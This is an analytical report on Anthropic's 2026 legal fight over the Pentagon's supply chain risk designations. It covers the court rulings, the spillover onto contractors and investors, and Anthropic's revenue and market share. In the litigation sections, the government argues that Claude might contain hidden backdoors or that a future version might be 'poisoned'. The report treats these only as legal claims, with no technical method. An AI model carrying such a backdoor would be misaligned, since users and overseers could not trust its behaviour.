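The new agreement may change that, because agencies will now pay for what they use. The government is expected to save $1 billion, according to the announcement. If all of this comes from the 40 percent discount, agencies would have to use $2.5 billion worth of Claude at list prices and pay Anthropic $1.5 billion, several times what it had expected from the whole public sector in 2026. The announcement gives no timeframe for these savings, and the agencies have not committed to a minimum spend. But Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes toward the company could still reduce its revenue (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*,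 2026).

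## The supply chain risk designation and what the courts allowed

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying from it. Its lawsuits challenged the supply chain risk designation, Hegseth's order to defense contractors and President Trump's order to civilian agencies, none of which an ordinary customer could have issued. The judges therefore had to decide which measures were simply refusals to buy and which were punishment.

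Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes, and only one court may hear challenges to exclusions under the newer statute. The company filed both cases on March 9.

### What the statutes allow

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, applies only to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that Congress wrote it in 2010 because it feared attacks on the department's networks through products bought from a global technology industry. The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system, such as one that controls weapons or handles intelligence. The secretary may keep a risky supplier out of those systems, whether it sells to the department directly or through a contractor. The law does not cover equipment that a contractor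 acquires only incidentally, which presumably includes the contractor's payroll software.

Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell committees of Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Department regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The statute does not require the secretary to warn the supplier. Judge Lin wrote that this is presumably because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no right to a hearing.

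The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and civilian agencies can use it too. It defines a supply chain risk more broadly, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use, according to the D.C. Circuit's September ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). An agency head who makes the same two written findings may refuse to contract with the supplier and may stop contractors from using it for the agency's work.

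The 2018 law also gives suppliers more protection. An agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before it acts, though it may delay both if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The supplier then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may review the exclusion.

Neither statute authorized the order Hegseth announced on X on February 27, which barred everyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". This was a secondary boycott, a ban on third parties dealing with the target. Read literally, it barred a shipyard with a Navy contract from using Claude to answer emails from its commercial customers. The government eventually conceded that the order had no statutory basis but never withdrew it, and at the first hearing its lawyer would not agree to an injunction against it. Lin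 pointed out that the department could have enforced the boycott without any statute, by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it.

Trump's order to civilian agencies had a similar problem. An early analysis in Lawfare argued that the 2018 law could support a government-wide ban only if the secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence issued exclusion orders alongside Hegseth's. Anthropic would also have been entitled to 30 days' notice. Neither official appears to have issued such an order, and Anthropic does not appear to have received the required notice.

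### The arguments on each side

The government's case starts from the fact that nobody can fully inspect a large language model. A buyer can only test it on some prompts and hope that it behaves the same way on others. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael called Claude a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The military also needs new versions regularly, and each one gives the supplier another chance to change what the model will do.

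Besides the two restrictions, the department cited the Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's part in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), an unsigned account of the September ruling, press reports that Anthropic placed in the record identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A commander planning the next operation could reasonably have wondered whether a future version of Claude would refuse part of the job.

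Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, stressed the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief supporting the government, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. His argument does not depend on Anthropic being malicious, because a supplier that openly follows its conscience can also leave a commander without a tool he was counting on. But the argument better supports changing suppliers than applying a label designed for saboteurs.

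Anthropic answered that it could not interfere with an operation because it has no access to deployed models. It also argued that the government was retaliating against it for its public statements about AI safety and had given it no warning or hearing. It learned the factual basis for the § 3252 designation only after it sued.

Anthropic's lack of access is a good answer to the fear that it might switch Claude off in the middle of a battle. It answers the concern about future versions less well, because Anthropic trains those and the Pentagon's tests cannot cover every situation. But the same is true of every other AI company, so the government still had to explain why Anthropic was a greater risk than OpenAI or Google.

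### The first rulings

Lin ruled first. On March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued, she issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

The injunction could not affect the § 4713 designation, which only the D.C. Circuit could review. Anthropic asked that court on March 11 to suspend the designation. On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused, but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported.

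Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The phrase "relatively contained" was more reasonable by April 8 than it would have been a month earlier, though it sounds dismissive next to those figures, because Lin had already suspended the boycott and the civilian ban, leaving only the exclusion from Pentagon work.

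The order also called Anthropic's refusal "the impetus for the determination", according to the text in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). This suggests that the judges saw the refusal as the cause of the designation, which would make it hard for Anthropic to prove that its speech was the cause.

### Judge Lin's judgment

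On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on every claim except one, without a trial, because the parties did not dispute the important facts.

Courts give the government more freedom to act against its employees and contractors over their speech than against the general public. It may drop a contractor over something the contractor said if its legitimate interest in running its operations outweighs the contractor's interest in speaking. In her free speech ruling, Lin held that this lenient test did not apply, because a permanent ban across the federal government, combined with a boycott reaching far beyond the government's supply chain, went well beyond what a customer does to manage a contract. She added that the government would lose even under the lenient test, because it had shown no security reason for such broad measures.

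Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures. Hegseth had complained in his post about the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". One reason Michael's memo gave for the increased risk was that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hostility in the press is strange evidence of a technical danger, because it does not make a model easier to sabotage.

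The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin found that it had not proved this, for two reasons. The first was that the government said it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights, so accepting the clause would not have spared Anthropic punishment. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the February ultimatum, in which Hegseth threatened to designate the company only if it refused.

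Her other reason is more convincing. The two restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and praised its work. The record contains no mention of a supply chain risk before the disagreement became public.

Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process. The measures damaged the company's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work, and together these losses entitled it to a hearing beforehand, except in an emergency. She relied partly on an August 18 decision in which the D.C. Circuit had required advance notice for Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". A hearing would have been useful because Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and the company could have explained at once why that was impossible.

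Michael stated on March 17 that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or even shut off Claude before or during an operation. The government dropped this claim during the lawsuit. Michael's second declaration, a week after the first, discussed only the risk from model updates, and by the summer the government was arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model that nobody can fully inspect. Lin concluded that the only remaining difference between Anthropic and its rivals was that the government did not trust Anthropic.

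That was not enough under § 3252, which Lin read as aimed at covert sabotage, nearly the opposite of publicly insisting on a contract term. She warned that if distrust alone were enough, the secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found arrogant or difficult.

The procedure was also poor. Hegseth announced the result on a Friday, Michael wrote his four-page memo on Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. The regulations require an assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael was the department's negotiator with Anthropic. Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any less intrusive measure. Lin concluded from all this, and from Michael's email the next day saying that a deal was very close, that the security rationale was a pretext.

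Anthropic lost its claim that the president had no authority to tell every agency to stop using its products, because Lin held that the company had not carried its burden. She still blocked the agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory and had come without a hearing. A future president might therefore be able to give a similar order for a better reason and with proper notice.

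### The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation

The D.C. Circuit heard arguments on May 19. Judges Katsas and Rao seemed sympathetic to the government, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25, they upheld the § 4713 designation over Judge Henderson's dissent.

They disagreed with her mostly about the word "manipulate". Katsas took it to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. On these definitions, a supplier can be a supply chain risk without a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, so under the definitions it manipulates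 the product and denies some uses of it. Katsas wrote that the company might well have noble intentions, but that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The text gives this reading some support. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary", and it attached the word "maliciously" to only one item in the list of threats. But the reading is far too broad. Every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so Google and OpenAI manipulate their products in the same sense. Under this reading, the definition hardly separates dangerous suppliers from safe ones, and exclusions depend mostly on the secretary's judgment about which are necessary.

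Henderson argued that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception. She wrote that the majority would treat a contractor as a certain threat merely because it was willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considered unreasonable. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. (The Clearinghouse's summary has Henderson arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, which is the reverse of her position.)

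The D.C. Circuit majority was also more willing than Lin to believe the department's concern was genuine. It noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had "on more than one occasion" stopped it from doing what government users asked. The main example in Lin's court was the CDC's trouble with the commercial model. The majority also cited the dispute over the overseas operation, which it said left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Amodei's assurance that Anthropic had no objection covered only that operation.

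The majority responded to the point about Anthropic's lack of access by saying that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". This argument is better than Michael's original claim about a shutdown in battle, and it fits Anthropic's account of its business, since the company promotes its ability to give Claude values through training. But the training in values may not extend to its military models, and the department could keep using an old version if it disliked a new one.

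Katsas and Rao rejected the remaining objections. They accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude to find a milder solution. They also excused the lack of advance notice, according to Bot Mutiny. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, the company had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to change his mind. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic had failed to persuade him afterward, it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. But an official may be more open to persuasion before he announces a decision than after he has defended it in court for three months.

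The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The ultimatum is good evidence for that finding because it made the designation depend on Anthropic's answer.

### Why both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on different designations under different laws. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252, whose definition is narrower. One designation could therefore fall while the other survived, even though Hegseth had made both on the same day and for largely the same reasons.

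The courts' findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded it for refusing a term. They differ partly because Lin was also judging the boycott and the ban on civilian use, which were not before the appeals court. Anthropic's refusal can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but not why a regulator of mortgage companies had to stop using it or why a shipyard should have had to give it up for commercial work. Lin's explanation is much more plausible for those measures.

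After September 25, contractors still could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but they could use it for civilian agencies, private customers and their own offices. The line between Pentagon work and other work is not always clear. In the spring, the Justice Department told Lin that a contractor with a general license could use Claude to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But that answer concerned the § 3252 designation, which Lin later struck down, and the department had said it might forbid such use in some other way. Contractors could not safely assume the same answer would apply under § 4713.

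Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling doesn't require this, but a company may find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that no employee used it on a defense project. A lawful exclusion can therefore produce some of the effects of the boycott.

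Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had let the department act without any process beforehand and had overlooked straightforward evidence of retaliation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. That is a small number to predict from, and Anthropic could lose again even if the court rehears the case.

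### What a later holdout could recover in court

The courts moved fastest against the broadest measures. Anthropic won temporary relief from the boycott and the civilian ban 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, and a final judgment after six months. Another company in its position could reasonably hope for the same, since the government could cite no statute for the boycott and had little evidence that civilian agencies were in danger.

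Anthropic has been excluded from Pentagon work throughout the litigation. The D.C. Circuit took six and a half months to decide the case, even on an expedited schedule, and by then the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other suppliers. If the full court now rules for Anthropic, the company will regain the right to compete for that work, but the Pentagon will not have to buy from it. Lin's judgment is also limited, because it orders the government to stop its unlawful measures but does not repay Anthropic for the sales it lost in the meantime.

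Anthropic also had unusually good evidence. The president and the secretary posted angry statements online, and the department produced its justification after announcing the result. A more careful administration could say nothing in public, cite only the refused contract term and use § 4713 from the start. Such a designation would probably survive under the September ruling, and any challenge to it would have to go to the court that issued that ruling.

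Even Lin's judgment protects a company's right to criticize the government, but not the company's use restrictions. A company that quietly refuses a contract clause has little speech to protect, and the government can stop buying from it. Explaining the refusal publicly gives the company a better claim if the government retaliates, although Anthropic's experience suggests that speaking out also makes retaliation more likely.

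## How the penalty reached private customers, partners and investors

The supply chain risk designation placed no legal duty on companies that did no work for the Pentagon, but it caused alarm well beyond defense contractors. Some businesses dropped Claude because a defense contract required them to, and others hesitated for fear of what the government might do next. Either reaction could cost Anthropic a sale, but a court can remove only the legal duty, not the fear.

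### What the law required of customers

Anthropic tried to reassure its customers on the day Hegseth announced his boycott, telling them that a designation under § 3252 could apply only to the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts and could not affect contractors' work for anyone else. On March 5, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the Pentagon's formal letter supported this reading and left "the vast majority of our customers" unaffected.

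Four days later Anthropic sued, and its executives told the court that the government's measures could cost the company billions. Customers who read both statements might not have felt very reassured, but the two are compatible. Amodei was describing what the letter required, while the executives were predicting how customers would behave and what would happen if the government enforced the whole boycott.

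Outside lawyers were more cautious than Amodei. In March, the law firm Goodwin (2026) advised contractors to prepare for possible limits on using Claude in commercial contracts or for internal work unrelated to the government. The advice was sensible at the time because Hegseth had announced a ban on such uses and nobody yet knew whether the courts would uphold it.

After Judge Lin suspended the boycott and the § 3252 designation on March 26, contractors' remaining duties came from the § 4713 designation. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a July bulletin to the law firm's clients, explains the standard contract clauses that implement it. A contractor must make a reasonable inquiry into whether it uses the excluded product to perform the contract, report any use within three business days and plan how to deal with it. The government acknowledged in court that none of this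 bars commercial use outside Pentagon work.

Even this narrower duty is hard to apply, because it covers how a contractor does its work as well as what it delivers. A company might sell the Navy a scheduling program that contains no AI but was partly written with Claude. The law firm A&O Shearman warned that an aggressive reading of the § 4713 rules could cover this, even if the programmers had an ordinary license for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The Justice Department had given Lin a more relaxed answer on the same point, but only about § 3252.

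### How contractors' demands outgrew the law

The Pentagon's chief information officer, who ordered the removal of Anthropic's products in March, also required contractors to confirm in writing within 180 days that they had complied. Only she could grant exemptions, and only in rare cases where no alternative existed. Contractors often had much less time, according to the *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which TechNet and three other technology associations filed in the D.C. Circuit in April. The associations' members reported that the department wanted them to start complying within days or weeks.

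By July, agencies and even offices within the same agency were sending contractors different forms with different deadlines. Mayer Brown had seen one form so badly worded that a contractor could arguably tick either box. Large contractors then wrote their own versions for their subcontractors. Some of these contractors asked whether any supplier further down the chain used Claude, or whether the subcontractor planned to adopt it.

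On one kind of form, subcontractors had to either certify that a comprehensive audit of their internal systems and suppliers had found no Anthropic products, or admit to using them and commit to removing them all by a fixed date. Neither option allowed a subcontractor to keep using Claude only for civilian customers, so the form had nearly the same effect as Hegseth's suspended boycott.

Some of these requests had little legal basis, because the underlying contract lacked the relevant clause. A subcontractor could have pointed this out, and Mayer Brown advised companies to answer only for the contracts and systems they had checked. But a small supplier may not want to argue about acquisition law with the company that provides most of its work.

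Many of the questionnaires also cited the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to lie to the federal government. Companies often don't know where they use Claude. The National Law Review noted that business units may have adopted AI tools independently, and that employees may unknowingly use other software that runs on Claude. The trade associations added that a contractor often cannot tell whether a line of code came from Claude. An executive who must sign a statement he can't fully verify has good reason to remove Claude from the whole company. The ban spread this way without any official having to threaten anyone, and the pressure continued after the injunction.

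### Costs to companies that had built on Claude

Removing Claude is simple for a company whose staff only use it to draft emails, but much harder for one that has built products around it. TechNet and the other associations described members that use Claude to write code throughout their systems, test their products against government security standards and find vulnerabilities. Some had found no workable substitute for certain tasks. In some cases, reaching the same level of security without Claude would take at least six months of development and training.

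These companies also had to review each Pentagon contract, then redesign the product or request a waiver. Microsoft (2026), which sells the department products that use Anthropic's technology, described similar burdens in a brief filed the day after Anthropic sued. It complained that the Pentagon had given itself six months to switch but made the designation effective immediately for contractors.

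The associations, which were supporting Anthropic, named no member that had suffered these costs and gave no dollar figure. But their estimate of the time involved is plausible, because the Pentagon itself needed about seven months to finish removing Claude. Some contractors may also recover part of the expense through higher contract prices, which taxpayers would fund. Mayer Brown advised contractors to record the extra labor and delay because these could support a claim for such an increase.

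The associations also asked whether a cloud company that hosts Claude alongside dozens of other models counted as a "partner" of the military under Hegseth's order. If so, the company might have had to stop offering Claude even to customers with no government connection. This would have been far worse for Anthropic than losing individual contractors, because it sells Claude through the large cloud platforms, whose owners also work for the Pentagon.

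### The deals in the sworn statements

In sworn statements in March 2026, Anthropic's finance and commercial chiefs described the damage to particular deals. One customer had paused a $15 million deal. Two financial firms would agree to deals worth $80 million only if they had the right to cancel, and a $10 million contract had shrunk to $5 million.

Customers demanded a right to cancel because a firm that signed a long contract in March risked paying for a product that the government might soon forbid it to use. That right shifts the risk to Anthropic, which can't rely on the revenue as much when it commits to buying computing power.

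These deals were worth $105 million, but only $5 million was a definite reduction. The paused deal could resume, and the financial firms were still willing to buy. Anthropic was also asking for emergency relief, so its executives had every reason to choose their most worrying examples and leave out unconcerned customers. Their statements are good evidence that these deals ran into trouble, since they were made under oath, but the deals are not a representative sample of Anthropic's business.

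In August, Lin summarized the harm to Anthropic without mentioning these deals. However, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated several broader facts from Anthropic's evidence as undisputed. Before the injunction, defense contractors that had connected Claude to their software were reassessing their reliance on it, and many were looking to stop using it. Over one hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about the consequences of associating with the company.

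However, the court did not say how many of the customers who inquired went on to leave. A hundred worried customers could mean a large loss or only a month of extra work for Anthropic's sales staff.

In the clearest completed loss, a partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched to a competing model to serve the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Fear of being associated with Anthropic probably played little part in the switch, because the president's order covered the FDA. The court did not say how much of the partner's spending moved to the competitor.

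Anthropic also feared that it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. That forecast assumed that the government would enforce all its measures and Anthropic could do no business with federal agencies or defense contractors. The injunction removed most of those conditions within a month, so the forecast is better evidence of what Anthropic might have lost from the boycott than of what it did lose.

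### Companies that stayed or played it down

Lockheed Martin, one of the largest defense contractors, said in early March that it would follow the government's direction and look to other suppliers of language models. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that the company expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single supplier for any part of its work. Lockheed's position was reassuring for its shareholders but not for Anthropic, since a customer that can switch so easily has little reason to resist the government. It also suggests that the trade associations' account applies mainly to companies that had committed to one model.

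Microsoft, by contrast, kept working with Anthropic after its lawyers studied the designation and concluded that it could do so on projects unrelated to defense. It then told Lin's court that even this permitted work carried new risks, because the government had labeled Anthropic a threat to national security and might still ban commercial dealings with it. Microsoft also said publicly that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance.

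Few companies could copy Microsoft, which can pay lawyers to review a new rule within days and is too important to the Pentagon for officials to drop lightly. A smaller contractor would face the same uncertainty with less protection.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors as well as its cloud partner, was more guarded. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to a Semafor report cited in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026). Jassy also met Amodei around that time. Anthropic could not count on Amazon to argue its case to an important customer, though that is not the same as Amazon abandoning it.

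### A split among investors

When the dispute broke out, Anthropic had recently raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, and investors expected it to go public soon. The court found that investors had raised concerns with the company similar to those of its customers. Mathews spoke to six Anthropic investors, who disagreed about both the refusal and its likely cost.

J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected Anthropic's position on surveillance and autonomous weapons but was disappointed that the company and the Pentagon had argued in public. He added that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities with far fewer constraints. But he expected little financial damage, because the Pentagon agreement was "really just one contract". Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's stance.

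Alberto Emprin, who runs 3LB Seed Capital, publicly supported Amodei. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to be a "net positive" because of the supporters it had won, and said Amodei would have been right even without that benefit. One of the six investors had recently sold their stake, but Mathews does not give the reason.

Six people are a small sample of the roughly 270 investors in Anthropic, and the largest investors will have the most influence. Lightspeed and Iconiq, two venture capital firms, were contacting other investors to look for a solution. This suggests they took the risk seriously, though it doesn't show that they wanted Anthropic to give in.

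Anthropic filed confidentially for a public offering on June 1, despite the dispute. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that the company could be worth more than $1 trillion when it listed, which would be more than two and a half times its valuation before the break. Investors who worried in March that the designation would cut Anthropic off from capital had much less reason to worry by the summer.

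### What Anthropic still warned of in October

In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could still lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protections, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The two financial firms had asked for such a protection in March. Anthropic also warned of "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the litigation ends.

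Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the February measures, Business Standard reported. The company thought the possibility serious enough to disclose eight months after the measures, when it had already won one of its two cases. But companies list risks in a prospectus partly because investors can sue them over omissions, so the warning does not establish that such losses occurred.

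The appeals court's September ruling gave contractors another reason for caution and prompted Blank Rome to advise them to consider dropping Anthropic entirely. CCIA, one of the four associations behind the April brief, warned that the ruling created uncertainty for any commercial technology company that wanted to work with the national security agencies.

The prospectus also described a government action that affected private customers much more directly than the designation had. The June limits on Mythos 5 were Commerce Department export restrictions that also covered Fable 5, another new model. To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. It later restored them but warned investors that something similar could happen again. Losing access to a model it was using would matter even to a hospital or bank with no military business, which could reasonably have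 ignored the supply chain label in March.

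## Revenue, market share and public support after the refusal

Anthropic's sales more than doubled in a single quarter in the spring of 2026, which suggests that fear of the government did not drive many private customers away. The collapse that seemed possible in March did not happen, though sales might have grown even faster without the refusal.

### Revenue through 2026

Anthropic's first public accounts appeared on October 26 in the prospectus for its share sale, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company's annual revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million the next year and then to $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). US securities rules require an auditor to check annual figures like these. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of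 short-term compute* that the interim statements are unaudited, so the figures for 2026 are a little less certain.

Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times its revenue for the same months of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, more than in all of 2025, and $11.6 billion in the second. An amended filing on November 2 added third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion.

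Lost business should have shown up most clearly in the second quarter, because President Trump and Hegseth acted on February 27, when the first quarter was nearly two-thirds over. Second-quarter revenue was 144 percent higher than first-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The rounded figures for 2025 imply growth of roughly 130 percent in the first quarter, so growth did not visibly slow in the second.

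Growth slowed to 47 percent in the third quarter. This could be a delayed effect of the dispute, if customers had let contracts run out over the summer, but Anthropic attributed part of the slowdown to lower prices on new models and contractual discounts, which took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. The appeals court ruled against the company five days before the quarter ended, too late to explain the slowdown. The change is also smaller in dollars than in percentages, since Anthropic added $5.4 billion in quarterly revenue over the summer, compared with $6.8 billion in the spring.

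Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second, but the dispute had little to do with it. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power bought under short-term commitments, which costs much more than capacity reserved years ahead, and to $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations.

Before October, outsiders had to rely on run-rate revenue. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, a research note for the data company PitchBook, puts Anthropic's run-rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in late May. It more than doubled while Hegseth's boycott was in force.

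Run-rate figures make a fast-growing company look larger than its accounts do. Anthropic had a run-rate of $47 billion in late May but recognized $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of the year. It also counts everything customers spend on Claude through cloud resellers, including the reseller's share. These practices affect comparisons with other companies, but they don't account for the growth.

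### The finance chief's forecast

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, made the March forecast of a loss of "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. He had adjusted the estimate for how likely each customer was to take a "maximal reading" of the measures, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. A customer who took that reading would presumably stop dealing with Anthropic even for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Rao therefore allowed for some customers reading the measures more narrowly, but he assumed that the measures would remain in place.

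The boycott and the civilian ban were in force for only about five weeks of the year. Judge Lin delayed her March injunction against them by a week so that the government could seek an emergency stay, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The § 4713 designation continued, but it restricted only Pentagon work.

A fully enforced boycott could plausibly have cost Anthropic several billion dollars. Nolan reported that nearly half of the company's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Half of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is more than $16 billion. If the Pentagon had made the cloud companies choose between their defense contracts and Claude, Anthropic could have lost far more than Rao predicted, at least until customers found another way to buy from it. The company also depended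 on its five largest customers for about a quarter of its revenue.

Rao predicted a reduction from what Anthropic would have earned without the dispute, so the actual results alone don't show that he was wrong. What Anthropic would have earned is hard to estimate because the company is growing so fast. In June, more than three months after the break, Rolfes expected Anthropic to recognize $35 billion to $44 billion in revenue for the year. Anthropic had recognized $33.2 billion by the end of September. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total will be about $50 billion, $6 billion above the top of Rolfes's range.

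A loss of $3 billion would be about 6 percent of that total, and an analyst who knew the run-rate in late May was off by more than that. The damage Rao described could be real and still not show up in the company's accounts, or it could equally be close to zero. In February, when the run-rate was $14 billion, the same loss would have looked serious.

Losing customers may have cost Anthropic less than the value of their contracts. A company that pays a premium for computing power at short notice probably has more demand than it planned for. If it loses a customer, it can use the freed capacity for another customer or rent less of the expensive capacity. This argument is stronger for the third quarter, for which Anthropic reported the problem, than for March, and it doesn't apply to customers who would have signed long contracts.

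Rao also warned that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence. But by early June Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, and at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

Ordinary enforcement of Anthropic's rules may put more money at stake than the Pentagon dispute did. The company estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. For the first nine months, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, several times what Anthropic had expected from the whole public sector. Anthropic loses future income whenever it cuts off such a customer. But rivals also forbid much of what the policy forbids, such as fraud, and the estimate doesn't separate violations of these common rules from violations of the stricter ones on surveillance or weapons, so it doesn't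 measure the cost of keeping the stricter rules.

### Share of business customers

A company's revenue can grow while its market share falls, so the two have to be measured separately. Ramp, an expense management company, publishes a monthly index of how many businesses on its platform pay each AI developer, by corporate card or invoice. A business that pays two developers counts for both.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI |
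|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |

The October figures are from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, those for December and January from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), and those for April from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Google was far behind both companies in January, at 4.5 percent. The index may understate its position, because a business that gets Google's Gemini as part of a larger software subscription doesn't pay for it separately.

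Anthropic was already gaining quickly before the ultimatum. Its share of businesses rose from about 4% in January 2025 to about 20% a year later. Adoption then sped up during the period that included the dispute. Anthropic gained almost 15 percentage points between January and April 2026, compared with about 5 points in the previous three months, and passed OpenAI for the first time in April.

This is good evidence that ordinary American businesses did not abandon Anthropic, but much weaker evidence about the customers with the most to fear. A large defense contractor probably buys Claude through a cloud company, so its payment goes to Amazon or Microsoft and might not register as a payment to Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* adds that the index records whether a company pays a developer, not how much. A contractor that cut its spending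 on Claude by 90 percent would still be counted as a paying customer.

Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, was not convinced that the lead would last. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, as pretty good, cheaper for the same tasks, and very easy to switch to. If switching is that easy, customers can leave over price or worry about the government, and can come back just as easily. The April figures also cover only the first two months after the break.

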